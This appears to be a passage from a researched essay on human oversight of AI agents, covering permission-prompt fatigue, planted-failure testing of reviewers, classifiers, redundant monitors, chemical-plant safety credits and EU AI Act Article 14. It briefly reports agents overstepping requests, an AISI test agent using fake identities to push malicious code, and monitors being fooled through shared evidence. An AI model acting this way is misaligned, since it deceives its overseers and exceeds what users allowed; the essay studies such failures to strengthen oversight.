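The testers' answers to safe commands would help narrow down the causes. Suppose they refused 3% of safe commands early on, which is the refusal rate among Claude Code's users. If they then read fewer of the prompts, the rate would fall in proportion, to about 0.9%. If they became more reluctant to refuse but could still tell safe from dangerous equally well, the rate would fall to 0.5%, according to the signal detection formulas. If they became worse at telling the two apart but kept the same criterion, the rate would rise to about 12%. Anthropic's article doesn't report how often the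 testers refused safe commands.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

An experimenter could randomly assign how many prompts people see before a dangerous command, whether they rest just before it, how involved they are in the agent's work, and what share of the earlier prompts deserve refusal. The command would be the same for everyone. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the share of people who refuse it.

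| Change | Depletion | Monotony | Learned rarity | Long-standing habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 safe prompts beforehand instead of five | Falls | Falls | Falls | Low in both groups |
| Ten minutes' rest after the 60 prompts | Recovers | Recovers at least partly | No change | No change |
| People write some of the commands themselves | No change or a further fall | Recovers | No change | Little change |
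| One earlier prompt in ten deserves refusal, instead of none | No change | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers slowly |

If refusals no longer fell when the numbers of prompts were randomly assigned, differences between sessions probably caused the original result. The experimenter would have to track people who quit before the 60th prompt, because otherwise the late group would again contain an unusual set of people.

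If people's performance recovers after ten minutes away from the screen, learned rarity can't explain the recovery, because they learn nothing during that time about how common dangerous commands are. Having people write commands would then help to separate depletion from monotony, since writing commands is extra work but breaks the routine.

An experiment with about 100 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%. Detecting a smaller effect, such as rest raising refusals from 5% to 10%, would take about 430 people in each group.

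### Fewer prompts, and prompts that show more

If danger seems rare because most prompts are safe, an obvious remedy is to stop asking about safe actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of asking. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading recent bank transactions, went beyond what the user had requested.

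One group had to approve or refuse all 18 of the agent's actions. A second group saw only ten, chosen by an AI model, including all seven unrequested actions. This raised the share of prompts that participants should have refused from 39% to 70%, but the second group didn't refuse the unrequested actions more often. It approved 46% of them, compared with 40% in the first group. A third group wrote rules in advance about what the agent could do, and mostly told it to ask for approval. These participants got about 11 prompts each and approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw.

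This is only weak evidence against learned rarity. A session of 18 prompts in about 11 minutes leaves little time to learn or get tired, and 39% is far from rare. Some of the actions also sounded helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people in the first group allowed. The third group's results are even harder to compare, because its members' own rules determined which prompts they saw.

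*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compared prompting policies in a computer simulation that assumed each prompt makes the next approval more likely. The best policy depended on the assumed strength of this fatigue. The paper concludes that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter.

People also need enough information to recognize a dangerous action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the approval prompt reveals the problem.

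In one study, 80 people each decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which were malicious. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the malicious requests, even though these were common and the session lasted only about 20 minutes. A prompt that also showed the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps reduced this to 33%. When the prompt connected those steps into a statement of what the action would do, people approved 24%, but the study was too small to establish that the drop from 33% to 24% was a real improvement.

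Better prompts took more work to answer. Between the conventional prompt and the fullest one, the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds and the NASA-TLX workload score from 27 to 43. Depletion theory would predict that people tire sooner when answering such prompts, but 12 decisions are too few to test this. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary how common malicious requests are.

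Missing information is a problem in ordinary use, though it probably doesn't explain why Anthropic's testers missed a clearly dangerous command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. A clearer display isn't always enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

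### Reviewing plans instead of commands

Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. In plan mode, the agent studies the task and proposes changes, and normally edits nothing until the user approves them. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely. An underload theorist would expect this, because each plan is different and reviewing it gives the user some control over the work.

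But the two rates could differ even if people were equally attentive to both. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands need changing, a perfect reviewer would reject them at exactly these rates. According to Anthropic, the option for turning down a plan is "No, keep planning", after which the user says what to change. Many rejections may therefore be requests for a different approach, not responses to danger. People may also use plan mode mainly for work they care about.

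Plans also give people more information to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. To find out whether people pay closer attention to plans, Anthropic would have to plant a dangerous step in some plans and count how many users caught it.

Reviewing a plan carefully can't replace checking the actions that follow. A plan to delete old test data looks the same whether the agent later deletes the right folder or the wrong one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes this point about approving high-level plans in general.

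Programmers don't necessarily rely on either kind of approval alone. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits beforehand, watched the agent as it worked and reviewed the results afterward. But some of their habits led them to rely too much on the agent's plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites the same research for the finding that developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

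### After people notice a failure

A visible failure should interrupt a routine and remind people that the agent can be wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how long this reminder lasts. In the study, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, and in the remaining two, it contained a defect that passed the check. In one of these, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

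Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single correct task seems too little work to exhaust anyone, so the result fits a quick return to routine or trust better than it fits depletion. However, the 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

Feedback on people's own mistakes may have had a longer effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been wrong. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in that round and 51% in the next. They checked the code about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Still, a company that plants dangerous commands would do well to give people repeated feedback on the ones they approve.

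Inattention wasn't the only reason people missed defects. In 65 of 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the required test. But in 23 cases they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example, which could easily miss the defect. In five others, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realize what it meant. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%. Participants also judged their own checking poorly. In 79% of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

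Human review can still work. In July 2026, an agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a real software project, but a human maintainer refused the code, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

### Remedies for a tired reviewer and a bored one

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities people need to do it. They draw on research about fatigue and complacency to propose many remedies for developers and employers. The table groups the main remedies by the theory of vigilance that would support them.

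| Proposal | Account it fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory breaks, and shifts that share long tasks among several people | Mainly depletion | Reviewers can recover |
| Reviewing a batch of related actions together | Depletion | Reviewers make fewer separate judgments |
| Automatic checks of anything that needs no human judgment | Depletion | Reviewers save their attention for hard cases |
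| Rotation between tasks, or between work with and without AI | Both | The change interrupts the routine and may give some rest |
| Questions such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind | Underload | A reflexive click is no longer enough |
| Recording one's own view before seeing the agent's | Underload | The reviewer has to work on the problem |
| Planted errors, which they call canaries | Underload | The usual answer is sometimes wrong |
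| Regular practice without AI | Mainly underload | The reviewer stays involved and keeps the necessary skills |
| Reviewers who don't benefit from approval, and no targets for output | Neither | Reviewers have less reason to rush |

They recommend combining several of these measures, but some work against each other. Adding a question about evidence to every prompt would give a programmer dozens of extra judgments to make each day, which is the burden that batch review is supposed to reduce. An employer could get some of both benefits by asking for approval less often and asking more of the reviewer each time. That would fit both accounts, as long as the batches didn't get so large that people skimmed them.

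An employer could easily plant errors by changing the text of a prompt during real work, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Reviewers who miss the planted commands could then get a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to evaluate performance.

Separating the reviewer from the person who benefits is harder, because a programmer working alone wants the task finished and is also the only person checking the agent. More rest or variety would not remove that conflict.

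### Giving most of the prompts to a classifier

Anthropic chose to take most of the reviewing away from people, which fits Hancock's advice to design systems so that people don't have to keep such watches. It released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it available to all users in July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). A week after publishing the experiment, it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code on every plan.

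The experiment is good evidence for this change for routine prompts, because the classifier did far better than the testers. It is weaker evidence that the classifier alone is safe enough. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval doesn't work, but notes that the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He worries, for example, about a software package with instructions to fetch some files before running its tests, using a program that secretly steals data.

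In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the agent has repeatedly tried actions classified as dangerous, so the user has good reason to look closely. But when the classifier wrongly allows an action, the user gets no approval request, just as a robotaxi doesn't request help with a hazard it hasn't detected.

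Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment is weak evidence of how well they would do this, because the testers approved a stream of prompts on projects that didn't matter to them. Someone who seldom sees a prompt may read it more carefully but have less practice at judging what a command will do.

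## How far to rely on a human supervisor while the theory is unsettled

Suppose a company lets an AI agent work on its live systems and has a person approve each action. Out of 1,000,000 actions, 100 would do serious damage. A reviewer who catches 20% of these lets 80 through, and one who catches 90% lets 10 through. The company needs to know roughly what share its reviewer would catch before it gives the agent that access.

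One could argue that a company shouldn't count on a human reviewer at all while psychologists disagree about why attention fades. The reviewer's detection rate depends on the design of the job, and the two accounts of vigilance recommend different designs. On this argument, the company can't know what the detection rate will be, and if it follows the wrong account, it could make the reviewer worse at catching errors while believing that it had made the system safer.

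A company can measure a supervisor's detection rate without a theory of attention. Covert tests at one airport, for example, showed that screeners missed about a fifth of prohibited items. But a detection rate describes performance in the job as it was tested, and companies keep changing the job.

### What 29 catches in a row can show

The company can plant harmless failures among the real approvals and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 29 out of 29, the company can be 95% confident that the true detection rate is at least 90%. A reviewer who catches 90% of failures would catch 29 in a row only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹), and a worse reviewer would do so less often. Showing a detection rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take 299 catches in a row.

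If the reviewer misses one planted failure, the company needs 46 in total to support the same 90% claim, and with two misses it needs 61. A reviewer who catches 95% of failures on average has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 in the shorter test, but a 41% chance of passing if the company plants 61 and allows two misses.

The calculation also assumes that all the failures test the same person under the same conditions. If the company spreads 29 planted failures over ten reviewers, each sees about three, and a reviewer who catches only half of all failures has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. The average detection rate can also be good even if detection declines during the watch. The company would need about 200 planted failures in each period to distinguish a detection rate of 90% early in a watch from one of 80% late in it.

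Waiting for real failures would take far longer than planting them. If one action in 10,000 fails, it would take about 290,000 actions to see 29 failures, or 580 working days for a reviewer who handles 500 approvals a day. The company would also have to discover every failure the reviewer missed, including those that did no visible damage. If the company plants one failure per 1,000 actions, the reviewer will see 29 in about 58 days.

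Planting makes failures more common, though. Real failures occur 0.1 times per 1,000 actions, so planting one per 1,000 raises the total to 1.1, eleven times as many. Because of the prevalence effect, the reviewer's measured detection rate may be higher than it would be without planted failures. If detection fell by ten percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency, a pattern like the one Mitroff and Biggs found, a reviewer who caught 90% of failures during the test would catch about 80% after the planting stopped.

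The simplest solution is to keep planting failures. The supervisor's raised expectation of failure then applies to real failures too, so the measured detection rate is a fair estimate for both, as long as the planted failures are as hard to recognize as the real ones. The company could instead plant fewer and fewer failures and watch whether detection falls. But if it planted them only as often as real ones occur, collecting 29 would again take 290,000 actions.

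### Applying the result to a different job

Suppose the reviewer passes the test while supervising one agent in 20-minute watches. The company then wants to lengthen the watches to an hour, starting with the night shift, when few approval requests arrive. A manager who thinks this is safe is relying on the depletion account, in which gaps between requests let attention recover. According to the underload account, the night shift is the worst place to start, because the reviewer has too little to do. The 20-minute test can't show which account is right.

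A change of role is even harder to judge from old results. If the reviewer goes from supervising one agent to five, a depletion theorist expects detection to fall, while an underload theorist may expect it to rise if the agents do different kinds of work. The company therefore can't tell whether detection will get better or worse. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that findings about oversight may not transfer between contexts. They also note that nobody has settled how often to repeat oversight tests, for example after an update to the AI system or a change of staff.

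The theories can help decide how much retesting a change needs. A brief check is enough for a change that both theories expect to help, such as a clearer display of what a command will do. If they disagree about a change, a full new test is needed before anyone relies on the figure from the earlier test.

Failures may also become rarer because the agent improves. Suppose a new model causes 10 failures per million actions instead of 100, and reviewers' detection rate falls from 90% to 60% because they now expect fewer failures. They miss four failures per million actions instead of ten. A company that still assumed a 90% detection rate would expect only one miss and so overrate its reviewers, but its systems would be safer than before. Even if the reviewers caught nothing, they would miss ten failures, the same number as with the old model.

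This reassurance no longer holds if the company gives the better model more work. Ten times as many actions would bring the failures back to 100, and a reviewer who caught 60% would miss 40 of them. The new model's remaining failures may also be harder to recognize than the old ones, and the company could find this out only by planting new failures of that kind.

### Choosing a design before the evidence is in

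The company can't yet measure a detection rate for a new job, so it has to start with a guess. The table compares three designs using invented detection rates. "Lighter load" means fewer approvals per person. "Added involvement" means the reviewer also does some of the agent's work. The third design has regular breaks and an occasional task that doesn't compete with the approvals, such as a spoken question the reviewer can answer without looking away.

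| Design | Detection if depletion is right | Detection if underload is right | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter load | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Added involvement | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Breaks and an occasional question | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If p is the probability that the depletion account is right, a supervisor with a lighter load catches 50 + 30p percent of failures on average. This exceeds the 70% caught with breaks only when p is above two-thirds. Added involvement does better than breaks only when p is below one-third. Between those values, breaks are the best choice, although another design would be better if the true account were known.

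Breaks also limit the damage from a wrong guess about which account is correct. With breaks, the company would miss 30 of 100 failures under either account. If it chose one of the other designs and was wrong, it would miss 50. A company that could survive 30 missed failures but not 50 might choose breaks even if it were 80% sure of one account.

These conclusions assume that the design catches 70%. Both accounts support breaks, but the evidence for spoken questions comes mainly from one driving experiment by Mishler and Chen. If the design caught only 60%, it would no longer have the best average at any value of p, though its worst case would still be better than the others'.

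The value of p also differs from job to job. Someone who judges 20 images a minute is more likely to be overloaded than a remote assistant who waits an hour between requests, so the company should look at the pace of work before it assumes even odds. It is also possible that neither account explains most of the misses. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions. If habit or poor information caused this, all three designs might catch too few failures, and the company would do better to stop relying on approvals.

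A trial could soon make the compromise design with breaks unnecessary. To tell an 80% detection rate from a 50% one, the company would need to plant about 40 failures under each of the other two designs, the lighter load and the added involvement. If it planted one failure per 1,000 actions, the trial would take 80,000 actions, during which about eight real failures would occur. Since one design catches 80% and the other 50%, reviewers would miss 2.8 of these on average, compared with 2.4 under the design with breaks. The trial would therefore add 0.4 missed failures on average, and using the better design afterwards would prevent ten per million actions compared with using breaks. Where one missed failure could kill somebody, the company should run the trial in a simulator and keep the design with breaks until the results are in.

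### Two bored reviewers

Adding a second reviewer seems to avoid the problem of choosing. If each reviewer misses 20% of failures and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4%, so four of the 100 failures get through. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the general rule for combining two checks:

P(both miss) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁),

where M₁ and M₂ are misses by each check. What counts is how often the second reviewer misses the failures that got past the first one, and this can be much higher than the second reviewer's overall miss rate.

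Boredom makes it higher because it affects both people at the same time. Suppose three-quarters of the failures occur in lively hours, when each reviewer misses 5%, and a quarter occur in dull hours, when each misses 65%. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall. But together they miss

0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.65² = 10.75%,

so about 11 failures get through instead of four. This happens even if the reviewers never influence each other. If each also relaxes because a colleague is checking, the result will be worse.

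How a company should arrange its second check depends partly on which theory is right. Two reviewers who start their shifts together get tired together, so if exhaustion is the problem, staggering their shifts would help because one would be fresh when the other was tired. Staggering would do little against boredom if the work is monotonous, since a fresh reviewer faces the same queue.

Fully alert reviewers can also make the same mistake if they share information. If an approval prompt hides the fact that a file contains private invoices, a second person who reads the same prompt learns nothing more. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study of AI systems that approved payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors exploited a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of legitimate payments, while the best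 vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%. The monitors were software, but two people who rely on the same misleading document have the same weakness.

Anthropic's experiment roughly illustrates this with a person and a machine. The testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that the classifier allowed. The commands the classifier missed thus seem to have been harder for people to catch too. A company that wants a person to catch the classifier's mistakes should measure how often people catch those specific mistakes.

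A more independent check would use different evidence and fail for different reasons, as a second sensor on the delivery robots would. For an AI agent, a reviewer could read the proposed command while software compares the files the command would change with those the user mentioned. A second person can still be useful for other reasons, such as keeping a colleague company in a test car.

### The credit a chemical plant gives its operator

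Engineers in chemical plants have long had to estimate how often human safeguards fail. In layer-of-protection analysis, they estimate how often something will go wrong and multiply that rate by the probability that each protection fails when needed. Suppose a valve sticks once in ten years, a relief system fails one time in 100, and an operator who should respond to an alarm fails one time in ten. The expected accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one accident in 10,000 years. If the operator actually fails three times in ten, the rate rises to one accident in about 3,300 years.

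Multiplying the layers' failure rates is valid only if the layers don't fail together. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2011) lists the usual conditions for counting a layer. It must be independent of the other layers and of whatever started the accident, and it must be able to do its job in time. The company must also maintain it and have evidence for the failure rate it claims. A programmer who gives an agent a mistaken instruction, for instance, is a poor check on the resulting action because they are not independent of its cause.

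IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety systems in the process industry. Slides from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) count operator actions as part of a plant's basic control system, a definition taken from a separate report on process safety. According to the slides, the standard lets a company claim that this system reduces risk by a factor of less than ten, and gives little or no help with human factors.

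*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets a similar threshold for alarms. An alarm and the operator's response count as a low-integrity safeguard if together they reduce risk by a factor of up to ten. A company that claims a larger reduction has to treat the whole chain, from the sensor to the equipment the operator controls, as a safety instrumented system and follow IEC 61511. The standard allows an operator to be part of such a system, so a company can claim more than a factor of ten for a safeguard that relies on a person if it meets these stricter requirements.

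The regulator leaves open what reliability to assign operators, so the limit does not mean that they succeed nine times in ten. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for deciding whether an alarm response deserves one "credit", which means a failure probability of 0.1. The tool takes account of how soon the operator must respond and how long the decision and the corrective action take. An alert a fifth of a second before impact, like the one in the Tempe crash, would get no credit however attentive the driver was.

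This scale makes it easier to compare human safeguards. If d is the detection rate, the risk reduction factor is 1 / (1 − d), provided the person can stop every failure they detect:

| Supervisor | Detection rate | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who just meets the 29-catch standard | 90% | 10 |
| Reviewer in the invented design with breaks | 70% | 3.3 |
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 1.2 |

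Even the factor of ten applies only to someone responding to a clear signal that something is wrong, which is much easier than noticing a silent failure. An approval prompt appears whether or not anything is wrong. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a prompt before every action is like an alarm that is false 9,999 times out of 10,000. To claim full credit for its reviewers, an AI company would have to show that they get a much better signal, or measure directly how often they catch dangerous actions.

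Some companies give human response no credit as a safeguard. This is simple and cautious, but a company that removes the person may have to accept more interruptions, since an automatic stop would halt the plant at every false alarm. Process Improvement Institute (2026) argues that a human response can be a great safeguard because people can recognize a false alarm and prevent an unnecessary shutdown. I would not extend this argument to detection, because someone who is good at judging alarms may still be bad at watching for failures when no alarm sounds.

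### What Article 14 requires

European law will soon require human oversight of many AI systems, but it sets no such number. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, override its output, stop it safely and remain aware that they may be prone to automation bias.

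Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. It will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, for example in education or hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

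Much depends on what "effectively" means in Article 14. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that "reduces occurrence and severity of harms". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that merely rubber-stamping a system's output isn't the oversight Article 14 requires. On these readings, a company whose reviewers catch 14% of dangerous actions would have trouble defending its safeguard. But Article 14 requires a design that people *can* oversee effectively, so a company might argue that it complies even if its reviewers perform badly. Judging oversight by its results better fits the stated aim of preventing or minimizing risks, though the text sets no minimum detection rate.

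Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the system has a stop button and that the overseers have been told about automation bias. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set time and count the errors they catch. A checklist is cheap, but the Tempe operator would have passed much of it, because she had been trained, was subject to a rule against phones, and had a brake. Testing is expensive, and Langer and colleagues worry about the burden on small businesses. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing where it leaves doubt. For a job that consists of watching for rare failures, that doubt exists from the start, and planting a few dozen failures to test the overseers would not be a large expense.

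The AI Act also lacks safeguards on how long human oversight should last, which Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) criticize in *Better together?*. They accept that a law covering so many uses can't set one period for all of them, but think it could have required that overseers get enough time for each decision. The evidence for the 20-minute limit for European airport screeners is weak, but an inspector can at least check whether it is being followed.

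Article 14 requires a second person only when a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data, such as their face. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation prevents one person from following the other, but two people who compare the same blurred photograph with the same suggested match can still make the same mistake.

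### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and guidance documents and found that people generally can't do the oversight the policies require. Green also found that by requiring it anyway, governments create a false sense of security and make it easier to adopt faulty systems.

Most of Green's evidence comes from people judging an algorithm's advice, not from long watches. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overruled an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number of people in jail. Explanations of an algorithm's reasoning sometimes led people to trust wrong advice more. Automation bias also persisted after training,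 which suggests that the awareness Article 14 requires will do little by itself to prevent it.

This evidence adds to the case against unmeasured oversight because it doesn't depend on fading attention. A rested and interested official can still be bad at judging when the algorithm is wrong. But oversight doesn't always fail. Green mentions a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. An employer would have to find out whether its own staff can do the same.

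Green makes a good case against policies that treat frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping. If people must overrule an algorithm often, Green argues, the government should improve it or stop using it. These policies make even less sense when failures are rare, because a perfect supervisor would agree with the system almost as often as someone who approves everything without looking. The only ways to tell the two apart are to plant failures or search carefully for missed ones.

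Green also objects to laws that restrict only "solely" automated decisions, because an agency can escape them by adding a person who does almost nothing. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes a similar incentive to say that a system has a human in the loop without explaining what that person does. The AI Act seems to avoid the loophole Green describes. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not stop a system from counting as high-risk.

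Green wants institutions to justify both the algorithm and its oversight, rather than rely on individual overseers. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This would fit vigilance research well, since the agency could report the measured detection rate, the length of the watch, and how common failures were during the test. But a public body that approves an algorithm once may not notice when detection later falls, so the agency would have to repeat the measurement after major changes.

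### Accountability and the right to object

There are reasons to involve people besides catching errors. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person in the loop is there both to prevent unintended harm and to authorize actions with serious consequences. Corrêa and colleagues add that an AI system can't be legally liable, so human oversight helps ensure that somebody is. They also value human empathy. For example, a teacher who learns that a student is struggling at home can make allowances that a grading system would not.

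Oversight can also make decisions contestable, so that the people affected can object and have somebody reconsider. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in certain decisions made solely by automated processing. Reviewing an objection requires much less vigilance than monitoring a stream of decisions. A bank employee who hears an appeal against a refused loan looks at one case, in which the applicant has already pointed out what may be wrong. The employee might miss most of the mistakes in a stream of 1,000 applications and still handle that appeal well.

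I find this a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't show that oversight prevents accidents, because an appeal comes after the decision. An appeal can restore a loan, but not a pedestrian's life, and perhaps not a deleted database. Green adds that the right to appeal puts the burden on people who may not know about it or have the means to use it, and that human reviewers often fail to improve on the original decision.

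The wrong person can also be held accountable. Green warns that oversight policies shift blame from the leaders who design a system to frontline staff who have little power over it. A reviewer who signs off on an action is responsible for it on paper, even after six hours of nearly identical approvals and with no realistic chance of catching the mistake. Corrêa and colleagues say that the organization using the system should define and test the overseers' tasks before assigning them. That would also help divide blame more fairly. The reviewer could answer for ignoring a clear warning or watching television, and the employer for the length of the watch, the number of approvals and a detection rate it had never measured.
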